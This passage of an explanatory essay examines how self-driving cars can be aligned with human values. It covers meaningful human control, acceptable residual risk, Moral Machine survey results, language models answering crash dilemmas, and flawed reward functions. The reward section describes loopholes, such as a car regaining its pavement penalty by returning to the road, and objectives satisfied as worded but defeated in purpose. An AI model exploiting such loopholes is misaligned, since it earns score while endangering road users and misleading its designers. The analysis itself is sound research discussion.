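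Local law also affected the answers. One expert expected the car to overtake, believing that British law allows drivers to cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. The cyclist in the numerical example travels at about 12 mph, which would be slightly too fast for that exception.

### Meaningful human control

Suryana and colleagues based their interviews on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics in that debate feared a "responsibility gap", harm for which nobody could properly answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the idea a philosophical basis drawn from work on free will. Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

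A system meets the tracking condition when it responds to the relevant human reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends more on whether the machine's behaviour changes with people's reasons and intentions than on who operates it. A driver who has not noticed a cyclist has little of this control, even with both hands on the wheel. A robotaxi can have more if it gives cyclists extra room on a wet road because they may slip.

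*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study about medical software, summarises the tracing condition as a requirement that at least one person who designed or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does. Under this condition, a company could not excuse a crash by pointing out that the network had taught itself to drive.

The tracking condition does not determine whose reasons should take priority. In the video, the passenger wants to be on time, the cyclist wants room, and the road authority wants everyone to stay in their lane. A car that waits tracks the authority's reasons, and one that crosses the line tracks the passenger's. The condition is more useful for finding faults. If a developer changes a reason in a simulator, for example by adding a patient who needs to get to a hospital, and the car drives exactly as before, it is not tracking that reason.

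### Where the car may decide

If no fixed order of values suits every situation, designers can at least define the situations in which the car may choose. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a value-aligned version of the operational design domain, using a motorway journey as its example. This version also specifies which goals the car may sacrifice for others and when it must pass the decision to someone else.

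| Part of the domain | Motorway example |
|---|---|
| Conflicts the car may settle | Emissions, travel time and smooth traffic, in no fixed order |
| Condition for entering | The car does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds |
| Conditions throughout | Normal motorway traffic, an agreed destination, and no plan to exit within 30 seconds |
| When the car asks the driver | It is 85% confident that the trip will take over 20% longer |
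| When the car hands over control | It is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds |

The driver sets the 20% limit. On an hour-long trip, the car may slow down to save fuel or let a lorry merge, as long as it expects to lose no more than 12 minutes. In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), Rakow and colleagues suggest that punctuality may matter more than saving energy on the way to an important meeting, and less on a leisure trip.

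Designers can also remove some conflicts before the car has to settle them. Suppose a car passes cyclists closely to save time and cannot detect that this frightens them. Rakow and colleagues point out that its designers could add sensing that recognises discomfort, forbid close passes, or relax the goal of arriving quickly. Any of these may be enough, and the last two do not require the car to interpret anyone's feelings.

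They leave open how often a car may set a value aside before it counts as misaligned. One possibility they mention is that environmental concerns should outrank efficiency for more than half of the distance. A planner could satisfy this by saving fuel on just over half of the route, where doing so adds no time, and ignoring emissions on the rest. This would meet the requirement as worded but defeat its purpose, so the problem of interpretation arises again.

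### Handing over at speed

Passing a decision to a person takes time. In 30 seconds, a car at 108 km/h covers 900 metres, and its driver has some chance to look up and take in the traffic. But AIhub's article opens with a dog running into the road, and the car has a fraction of a second to choose between the dog, the roadside barrier and the oncoming lane. A car travelling at 72 km/h has 1.25 seconds to respond to the wobbling cyclist. LaCroix notes that human reactions are too slow to help in such cases, even when the car has a driver.

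Rakow and colleagues plan for this by having the car estimate the last moment at which an answer could still help and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. In the dog example, that moment passes before the car can ask, so the car would have to use the fallback. It therefore still needs a rule for emergencies, chosen in advance, such as braking in a straight line. Rakow and colleagues list decisions under time pressure among their unsolved problems.

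Even with more time, people may decide badly. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes how weapons operators often have an incomplete picture and little time, and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that adding a person guarantees nothing if the system works far faster than humans can. An expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues similarly said that drivers' attention fades when they only supervise.

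Carmakers have not found an easy solution to this problem. According to Caradisiac, BMW and Mercedes launched level 3 systems in Germany and the United States under very restrictive conditions, then went back to systems that the driver must supervise throughout. These systems make the driver responsible at every moment, but they depend even more on the driver staying alert.

Handing the decision to a person works best when the car can wait safely for an answer. A car behind a slow cyclist can keep its distance for several minutes while a passenger or remote operator decides. Several of the experts expected the person in the car to take over and cross the yellow line. This lets somebody with time to think decide, but it also lets the manufacturer keep a perfect legal record while its customer breaks the law. If designers can foresee that people will take over in a situation, they should share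 responsibility for the result.

### The test for acceptable misalignment

The most general case for living with imperfect alignment comes from van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*. They consider two routes to full alignment. Engineers could build a machine that is itself a moral agent, but this might require something like consciousness, and such a machine might not share human values anyway. Or engineers could give the machine a set of values, which raises four challenges:

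- Somebody has to choose the values, and that authority may not represent everyone.
- A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- People's values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to encode or teach values together with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

From these challenges, van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice. The challenges show only that alignment may fail in many ways, not that it must, especially for a machine with a narrow job. A shuttle on a fixed route, for example, might never encounter a situation in which its values and those of the people around it lead to different behaviour. The weaker claim is still enough for their purpose, because designers who cannot rule out misalignment need to plan for it.

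They also deny that getting closer to full alignment is enough. Suppose one car behaves as people want in 999 situations out of 1,000 but fails to give way to a wheelchair user in the other. A second car behaves as people want in only 990, and in the other ten it waits too long at junctions. The first car is better aligned by this count, but most people would rather share a road with the second.

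Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask when residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after precautions, is acceptable. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge that the residual risk is acceptable, but does not fully define what "acceptable" means. Van Lier and colleagues propose that the risk must be limited, justified and open to revision.

They judge whether a risk is limited by the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks could add up, as well as by probability and severity. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but a catastrophic failure is not acceptable just because it is unlikely. They judge whether a risk is justified by asking who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. The judgment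 must also stay open to revision because conditions change. Their example is playground equipment that now burns children as temperatures rise.

The test can be applied to crossing the double yellow line. A company could limit the risk by allowing the manoeuvre only at low speed and with a long clear view. Justifying the manoeuvre would be harder, because an oncoming driver bears some of the risk and gains nothing, while the passenger saves three minutes and the cyclist no longer has a car behind. To keep the decision open to revision, the company could record every crossing and let the road authority withdraw permission for a particular road.

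### From learning robots to cars

Van Lier and colleagues wrote about robots that keep learning while in use and may acquire skills nobody anticipated. Designers cannot predict everything such a robot will do, so the group wants people to be able to anticipate roughly how it might surprise them, as they can with animals. A dog is unpredictable, for example, but its body, training and surroundings limit what it can do. The group also proposes introducing the robots as a social experiment, in small steps that people can stop or change. The framework has four stages, and the last column of the table gives a possible interpretation of each for a car.

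| Stage | For a learning robot | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Developers test it and match its appearance to its abilities | Developers test it and show others that nobody is driving |
| Context alignment | A group of experts decides where it may work | Regulators approve an operational design domain |
| Normative alignment | An organisation such as a hospital tries it out and rules out unwanted behaviour | A company runs a supervised fleet in a small area |
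| Individual alignment | People use it privately within the limits already set | People buy their own |

Much of the argument from the unknown is weaker for cars. A self-driving car has a narrow purpose that its developers chose, and the company trains the software before releasing it. Developers can run each version through the same simulated scenes and compare the results. They could not do this reliably for a household robot that keeps teaching itself new things after release.

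Software updates can make a self-driving car's behavior unfamiliar again. People learn to live with dogs because dogs today behave much like dogs ten years ago. A cyclist who has learned how much room a robotaxi leaves may find that it leaves less after an update, and nothing about the car's appearance would warn her. The comparison with animals therefore supports requiring companies to treat a noticeable change in driving style as a new risk and tell people about it.

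The third stage is the hardest to transfer. A hospital can identify its staff and patients, agree on rules with them and supervise the robot, whereas anyone may walk past a car on a public street. Private ownership may be a less urgent problem, since Twohig expects only companies to be able to afford fully self-driving cars in the near future. If he is right, a fleet operator could still monitor the cars and withdraw them.

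Experts can also make a setting safer by changing it to suit the machine. Van Lier and colleagues accept this only if the machine is the preferred option for the job and the burden on other people is reasonable. For example, a city could build separate lanes for self-driving cars, but one expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues warned that such lanes could exclude people who cannot afford the cars.

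The three-part test transfers more easily than the stages because it does not depend on how the machine learns. It applies equally to a neural network, a rulebook and a planner that weighs everyone's risk.

### Who accepts the risk for whom

One worry is that companies will use "acceptable misalignment" as an excuse, describing each injury as part of the risk society agreed to. Van Lier and colleagues anticipate this, and deny that a risk is acceptable because it is unavoidable or because the company has used every available safety measure. In their view, if the remaining risk is still too high, the machine should stay off the road.

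They also distinguish acceptance from acceptability, following the philosopher Behnam Taebi. People may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Strong sales of robotaxi rides show that passengers accept the risk to themselves, but are little help in deciding whether a pedestrian ought to accept it.

The comparison with an experiment raises a problem of consent. Patients in an ordinary medical trial agree to take part and can leave, whereas pedestrians in a city with robotaxis never agreed and can avoid the cars only by staying indoors. Defenders can reply that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, who by Waymo's figures have far more crashes that injure someone. That is a strong reason to allow the cars, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining injuries fall unfairly on one group.

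Van Lier and colleagues would leave much of the decision to a group of regulators, ethicists, specialists and other stakeholders. But somebody has to choose the members, and they may not represent everyone, which is the first of the four challenges again. The problem is smaller here because the group judges one machine in one setting and can change its mind, while an authority that chose values for every machine would have to be right about far more. Still, a group with no cyclists or disabled people could easily overlook who bears the risk.

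The decision to accept a risk may also get harder to reverse with time. Once a city has cut its bus routes because people use robotaxis, suspending the fleet would strand passengers, which the company can use as an argument against suspension. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who should oversee the stages and what laws would enforce them. One answer would be a permit that expires after a fixed period, with limits on injuries to each group of road users agreed before the first car arrives. To renew the permit, the company would have to show that the risk was still acceptable.

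## Whether people's moral judgments are stable and shared

A regulator who sets injury limits for each group of road users needs people's views about fairness to be reasonably stable. If those views change whenever a researcher rewords the question, there is no single set of views for a car to match. Researchers have presented crash dilemmas in several ways, and comparing the results shows which answers depend on the method.

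### Approving of a car but not buying it

In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who later helped create the Moral Machine, ran six online surveys. A total of 1,928 Americans took part through a website for short paid tasks, for 25 cents each. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports the results. The journal *Science* published the paper in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints it with notes.

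In the first survey, 182 people considered a self-driving car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. They also rated how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, which varied that number from one to 100, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

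The third survey asked people to imagine themselves in the car with somebody else. Even when that person was a family member, respondents rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale on average. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a car that would make this sacrifice, the median was 19 out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect them and their relative even if it had to kill 10 or 20 pedestrians. These figures are ratings of likelihood, not percentages of people who would buy each car.

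In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. They gave the algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten others a median of 50 points when judging morality and 50 when considering other people's cars, but only 33 when considering which to buy.

The last two surveys asked about regulation. People were more willing to have the law require the sacrifice from software than from human drivers, but their average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to minimise casualties.

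Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone is worse off when each person does what is best for themselves. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, one crash a year forces a car to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Each resident is equally likely to be in any of those eleven positions. The table gives a resident's approximate yearly risk of death.

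| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 |
| Her car protects her | Almost none | 10 in 1,000 |

She lowers her own risk by 1 in 1,000 if she picks the protective car, whatever her neighbours choose. But if everyone picks it for the same reason, everyone's risk is 10 in 1,000, when it could have been 1 in 1,000.

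A law that required every car to minimise deaths would solve the problem in this town, but it could increase deaths overall if it put people off self-driving cars. Suppose these cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in a country, and the law would save another ten people a year in crash dilemmas. If the law cut the use of the cars by 5%, the reduced use would lead to about 50 more deaths a year, while the law would save about ten people.

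This warning depends on what people said they would buy when they could not yet buy or ride in such a car. It also assumes private ownership, but a robotaxi passenger only chooses a ride, probably without thinking about crash dilemmas.

### Personal or mandatory settings

The table shows why the single mandatory setting that Gogoll and Müller propose is appealing. If residents choose their own settings, each has a reason to choose the protective one, and the town has ten deaths a year. A rule that binds everyone reduces this to one death.

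The "ethical knob" of Contissa and colleagues would leave the choice to the passenger but charge more for selfish settings. To deter everyone in the town from choosing those settings, the charge would have to matter more to each resident than a 1 in 1,000 reduction in her risk of death. A rich resident might pay it anyway and buy safety at the expense of pedestrians.

Moral disagreement is a better argument for the knob. About a quarter of the people in the first survey did not think the sacrifice was more moral, and a mandatory setting could kill them for a principle they reject. Some people might also want to sacrifice more than the law would require. An elderly man, for example, may be willing to die to save a child. A knob that passengers could turn only towards altruism would let him do this without increasing the risk to anyone outside the car, although it should not work when he has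 other passengers.

Gogoll and Müller's claim that one setting serves everyone's interests best also depends on the table's assumption that everyone is as likely to be the passenger as to be any one of the pedestrians. A man who drives everywhere and never walks would be safest if all cars protected their passengers, so the mandatory setting makes him worse off. Fairness to pedestrians might still require him to accept the rule, but he would give up some of his own safety by doing so.

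On balance, the case for a common setting is still stronger whenever a choice moves risk onto people outside the car. Robotaxi companies already have to choose how a whole fleet behaves, so for those cars the remaining dispute is mostly about whether the company or a regulator should choose.

### The option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine made its users choose which of two groups would die. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) suggests that this format created some of the preferences the survey found. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to kill either the man or the woman, and has no direct way to object.

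The study recruited about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States and excluded 647 who failed attention checks. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Some participants had to choose between two groups, as on the Moral Machine website. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

A second study, with 843 Americans, reworded the equal option. The first version did not mention killing, so people might have thought that nobody would die. In the new version, the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. The table combines figures from the article with figures Paulo and colleagues take from its supplement.

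| Share who would save | No equal option | Option to "treat equally" | Option to ignore the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% (disputed) |
| Children over elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Women over men | 87.7% | At most 2.1% | At most 7.4% |

The preference for women nearly vanished under both wordings. In the second study, 84.7% also wanted cars to ignore social status and 88.8% wanted them to ignore fitness. But 53.1% would still have spared law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

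Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean anybody wanted to share the road with racially biased cars. In a third study, they asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also considered age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants.

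In a reply published alongside the article, Awad and colleagues pointed out that users of their website could have ignored age, because the options in every dilemma differed in at least one other way. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. They also objected to the wording of the equal option, arguing that fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people."

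Bigman and Gray's second study worded the option more bluntly, which reduced the share of people who chose it by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from nine sliders, one for each preference, that users could adjust after the 13 dilemmas. Users could express a wish for equal treatment by leaving a slider in the middle. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common position was the middle, although users had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on.

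The sliders are weaker evidence about age than they seem. Each one started at the website's estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. A user who had spared several children in a row would have contradicted those choices by moving the slider to the middle, which meant that age should not count.

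### An error in the supplement

The disputed figure in the table matters because Paulo and Kirchmair rely on it in their book. They call the preference for saving the larger group perhaps their most important finding, and they cite the second study as evidence that people still have this preference when they can choose equal treatment.

Hölzer found the opposite in the supplement, which, as printed, gives 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. He cautiously concluded that the book appeared to have reversed the figures, and that this would undermine a central part of its argument.

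Hölzer read the table correctly, but the table seems to be wrong. In a note to their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues say that the supplement reversed the two numbers by mistake and that Bigman confirmed this to them. Both of the book's authors also co-wrote the chapter, so they have an interest in this explanation, but the article supports it. Bigman and Gray write that lawfulness was the only substantial departure from their first study. If the supplement were right, support for saving more people would have dropped from 60.0% to 17.9%, a far larger departure that they would hardly have overlooked.

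If the printed figures were right, the blunter wording would also have more than doubled support for equal treatment on this question while reducing it on the question about age. The correct figure is therefore almost certainly 81.6% for saving more people. Bigman and Gray posted their data online, so readers can check this.

The choice of the 39.7% who favored equal treatment in the first study is harder to interpret. Someone who believes that every life counts equally has a good reason to save five people over one, since five equal lives count for more than one. She might choose "treat equally" for that reason. Most people rejected the blunter option, in which the car would explicitly ignore the numbers.

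### What equal treatment would make the car do

*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) separates two ideas that the earlier surveys had combined. Impartiality excludes certain facts about the victims, such as gender, from the decision. The car must still hit someone, so a decision rule then determines what it does.

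Suppose a car with faulty brakes is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. If the rule is to stay on course, the woman dies. If the car chooses at random, each has a 50% chance of surviving. If it alternates, the outcome depends on the previous case. All three rules are impartial, although the woman might reasonably complain that the first gave her no chance.

The researchers asked 102 people about three dilemmas, each with three versions of the impartial option. The impartial option was most popular when it meant staying on course, with 76.1% of the answers, compared with 67.0% for random choice and 61.1% for alternation.

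People's choices depended more on the kind of victim than on the rule. They chose an impartial option 89.5% of the time when choosing between a man and a woman, and 73.5% of the time between a doctor and a homeless person. Between a child and an elderly person, they chose an impartial option only 41.2% of the time and saved the child the other 58.8%.

This result is the opposite of the majority view in both of Bigman and Gray's studies, although Bigman worked on all three. Perhaps people like the idea of treating all ages equally until they see that it means letting a child die because the car was already heading that way. The sample is small, and everyone in it answered nine similar questions, so the exact percentages should be given little weight. But the reversal makes it unsafe to cite any of these surveys alone as proof of what the public thinks about age.

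Impartiality can be combined with a rule, which is another reason not to treat random choice as the natural meaning of equality. A car that chose at random between hitting one person and hitting three would kill the larger group half the time. When Bigman and Gray offered people an option that favoured the smaller group outright, almost no one took it.

### From dilemmas to traffic

All these surveys used written descriptions or simple pictures and set no time limit. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, instead put people in a virtual car and had them decide whom to hit. They also tested whether drivers would treat a pavement as a safe place and avoid it, and whether they would sacrifice themselves. In general, participants spared as many virtual people as they could, and other features of the scene had limited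 influence.

This is useful evidence that people prefer to save more people, because it comes from a different method. But it provides little evidence about ordinary driving, since the scenes were dilemmas in which somebody had to be hit.

Veljko Dubljević, who studies the ethics of technology at North Carolina State University, thinks such dilemmas leave out much of what people judge. Route Fifty's *AI for self-driving cars doesn’t account for crime* gives his example of an empty self-driving car that will hit a car carrying five people unless it swerves into a pedestrian. A rule to minimize the number of victims would send the empty car into the pedestrian. But the five people might be terrorists who know the rule and are using it to kill the pedestrian.

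Dubljević proposes that software assess whether the person's intention, the act itself and the outcome are each good. For example, most people think it is wrong to run a red light, but many would excuse a driver who did so to let a speeding ambulance through. A driver who ran the same light because he was late would get less sympathy, even if neither driver hit anyone. The Moral Machine can't measure this difference, because its users learn who might die and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, but not why anyone is there.

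He and Cecchini, with colleagues, extend the argument in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, which proposes to move research beyond trolley cases to situations drivers actually meet. To separate the three parts of a judgment, researchers could show people eight versions of one scene at a red light, varying whether the intention is good or bad, the act lawful or unlawful, and the outcome harmless or harmful. If people judged the eight versions by outcome alone, a planner that minimised expected harm would match their judgments well. If intention changed their judgments, two manoeuvres with the same risk could still differ morally.

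The results would be easier to use for judging a car than for programming it to judge other people, because its cameras usually cannot detect their intentions. A car that tried to guess those intentions would sometimes put an innocent person at greater risk.

Dubljević gave people written information in his earlier experiments, and he wants to confirm the findings in virtual reality before anyone builds them into cars. Such studies may well show that people disagree even about situations where nobody has to die, as Suryana and colleagues found when they asked experts about the slow cyclist.

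### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have also presented the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models. The results matter for self-driving cars because some of these cars, including Waymo's, now use related software.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), Kazuhiro Takemoto adapted the survey to compare language models' choices with people's. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to spare the larger group, as people do. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested the same model with the Moral Machine's original texts and translations instead of Takemoto's own English descriptions, and GPT-3.5 preferred to save fewer people. Llama 2, which had answered Takemoto's questions, refused all of the new ones.

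The paper on the second test suggests that the instructions may have caused the difference in results. Takemoto had told the models to "indicate which case is better for autonomous driving", which may have prompted them to look for a right answer. The later instructions included no such request. But the scene descriptions also differed, and nobody tested the two changes separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

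Favouring the smaller group would be a serious difference from people's judgments. In a direct choice, users of the Moral Machine spared the larger group about three-quarters of the time. A majority also did so with every wording Bigman and Gray used, though its size ranged from 60.0% to 99.6%.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may give more stable judgments. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to many more models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how the models' judgments relate to their size.

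A language model that agreed more closely with the Moral Machine would not necessarily be a better guide. A model that matched the website's averages perfectly would favour executives over homeless people, a preference that users dropped when they had sliders. Before relying on a language model in a car, a developer would learn more by asking it about the same scene in several wordings and languages and checking whether its choice stayed the same.

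### Which judgments survive

The preference for saving more people appears to be the most stable. It appeared in forced choices, on the sliders, in the virtual car and in both of Bigman and Gray's studies with an equal option. Most people held it even when the passenger would die, although they were reluctant to buy a car that would act on it. That reluctance is consistent with a stable moral judgment, because people can believe that a sacrifice would be right and still hope not to have to make it.

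About 90% or more of people also wanted cars to ignore gender under every wording that let them say so. Support for ignoring social status was somewhat lower but still clear. The forced choices suggested the opposite on both, so a developer who programmed cars from the Moral Machine's averages would have built in preferences that most people reject.

Judgments about age are less consistent. The share of people who would save the young ranges from 22.2% to 96.1%, depending on the options, and the sliders and the surveys produce opposite majorities. The preference for saving law-abiding people is also uncertain. It was strong on the sliders, but only a bare majority shared it in Bigman and Gray's second study. A regulator who wants cars to ignore age, as German law requires, can defend that on grounds of equality but can't claim clear public support.

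How widely people share the stable judgments is less certain. The Moral Machine covered most of the world and found a preference for sparing larger groups in all three of its clusters of countries. But Bigman and Gray tested the option to treat people equally only in Britain and the United States, so the wish to ignore gender and status may be weaker elsewhere.

A study that varied only the question format could settle much of this. Researchers would give the same dilemmas to representative samples in a dozen or so countries, including some in Africa, and randomly assign each person to one of three formats: a forced choice, a slider that starts in the middle, or a list of options that states exactly who dies under each rule. If the format caused the gap on age between Bigman and Gray's second study (38.8%) and the 2025 study (58.8%), about 100 people per format in each country would usually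 be enough to detect it.

Researchers should question the same people again a few months later, because a judgment that stays the same when the question is reworded can still change over time. Some of the scenes should also involve small risks in ordinary traffic, such as when a car has to choose how much room to leave a cyclist with a lorry in the next lane.

Robotaxi companies can now test what people do as well as what they say. A company could offer some passengers a ride that takes a minute longer because the car gives cyclists more room, and record how many accept. It could then ask the same passengers, and the cyclists on the route, whether every car should give cyclists this extra room.

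## Whether training objectives match what people want from driving

Even if passengers and cyclists agreed on how much room a car should leave, a trained car would leave that much only if doing so raised its score. Its driving can therefore differ from what people want because the reward function ranks drives differently than people would.

### Rewards and ordinary driving

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argued that the goals engineers set for a car matter far more morally than how it would handle a trolley case. Her argument starts from the mathematical model she expected the software to use, a partially observable Markov decision process.

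A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward or penalty and moves to a new state. A chess program can observe the whole state because every piece is on the board, but a car can observe only part of it because its sensors have a limited range and parked vans block their view. In a partially observable process, the system estimates how likely each possible state is and updates those estimates after each observation. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward over all the steps to come. Engineers call that expected total the value function, and it follows from the rewards they choose.

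Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian will step out from behind it. If the car keeps its speed, it would hit a pedestrian who stepped out. If it slows down, it can stop in time but loses 2 points for the delay. With a penalty of 1,000 points for a crash, keeping its speed loses it 10 points on average, so the car slows down. With a penalty of 100, the average loss is only 1 point, so the car keeps its speed. The size of the penalty affects how the car passes every parked van, whereas the car may never encounter a trolley case.

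Roff points out that a car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty, while a trolley case involves a single decision with known outcomes. To teach a learning system to handle trolley cases, engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of them and specify the right outcome for each. She writes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

This last objection applies to ordinary driving too. People have not agreed how much delay is worth it to avoid a 1% risk to a pedestrian, yet engineers need a figure to train the car. Her case is stronger here because a badly chosen penalty can do harm more often, on any street. Her case also doesn't depend on her forecast about the mathematics, because it applies to any car that learns to maximise a score under uncertainty. She thinks it is absurd to give the car a moral duty not to kill, but reasonable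 to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

### Eight checks on a reward function

Researchers often give little explanation in their papers of why a reward function has the form it does. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on self-driving cars that learn from rewards. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for information missing from the papers, and applied eight checks to the reward functions.

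| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does it reward habits instead of results? | 13 of 19 publications did |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 reward functions preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept too many crashes? | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Does it contain loopholes? | One racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
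| Does it leave out something people want? | No count, but passenger comfort is their example |
| Does it count something twice? | No count, but a crash penalty can overlap with repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the published description complete? | 9 of 10 were incomplete |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function is faulty. Knox and colleagues treat failure on the other four as a warning.

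Most of the benefit of a drive comes at the end, which gives the software little to learn from on the way, so designers add points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some known methods of adding these points and penalties guarantee that the same drives still score best. Knox and colleagues found eight papers that added them among those they studied in detail, and none offered this guarantee.

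The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but one reward function from 2019 could score the crash higher. It gives a car travelling at 5 metres per second about 5 points every tenth of a second and deducts 10 points for a collision. The deduction cancels only about a fifth of a second of driving, so a car that crashes halfway has already gained far more points than it loses.

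The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has a different flaw. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 2 points when the whole car moves onto the pavement. The penalty depends on the change in how much of the car is on the pavement, so the car gets its 2 points back when it returns to the road, however far it drove on the pavement. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loophole of this kind in published results, perhaps because researchers notice such behaviour and adjust the rewards until it stops. The adjusted rewards may still fail in places where nobody has tested them.

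### How many crashes a reward function accepts

A reward function can prefer parking to a certain crash and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If S is the score for a safe trip, K the score for a crash and I the score for staying parked, the crash rate c satisfies

(1 − c)·S + c·K = I, so c = (S − I) / (S − K)

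With invented scores of +10 for a safe trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, the crash rate c at which driving and parking have the same average score is 10/20, or 50%. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even if the car crashes on 49% of its trips. Raising the penalty for a crash to 1,000 points reduces c to 10/1,010, or about 1%. Someone who took 500 trips a year at that rate would still crash about five times a year.

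A reward function published in 2018 for crossing junctions gives 1 point for getting across and deducts 10 for a crash and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. A car that waits out the 20-second limit therefore scores −1. If one ignores the time spent crossing, driving scores better than waiting whenever the chance of a crash is below 2/11, or 18%. At junctions with a poor view, the researchers allowed 60 seconds, so waiting the full time scores −3 and the acceptable chance of a crash rises to 36%. The car may therefore take more risk at junctions where its view is poor, which probably nobody intended.

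Knox and colleagues converted these crash rates into kilometres per collision and compared them with those of American drivers aged 16 and 17, who have the most crashes per kilometre. They multiplied the teenagers' crash rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk teenagers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

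The penalties would have to be much larger to match good driving. Waymo's figures work out to about one injury-causing crash per 150,000 ten-mile trips. If a reward function gave 10 points for a safe trip and none for staying parked, it would have to deduct about 1.5 million points for such a crash to make staying parked score higher than driving with a higher crash rate than Waymo's.

Researchers have a practical reason for using small crash penalties. A car that loses a million points for each crash early in training may learn that never moving is the best policy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the car improves, or starting with a car that already drives reasonably well.

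A trained car's crash rate also differs from the rate its reward function allows. Even with a small penalty, a crash usually scores worse than a safe arrival, so the car avoids crashes when it gives up no other reward by doing so. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely takes longer, as it does beside the parked van. These were research projects, so the results do not show what crash rates the reward functions of commercial robotaxis allow. A regulator would need the companies' reward functions to find out.

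### Putting a price on a good drive

Even a designer who passed these checks would have trouble writing down everything people want. If a taxi earns points for progress, one that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. Passenger comfort is also hard to specify, since braking late can frighten a passenger without putting anyone in danger.

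One proposal is to express everything in money, so that designers don't have to invent an exchange rate between minutes and injuries. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a minute's delay costs 33 cents, the same as a one in 35 million risk of death. The car should then accept a minute's delay to avoid any larger risk.

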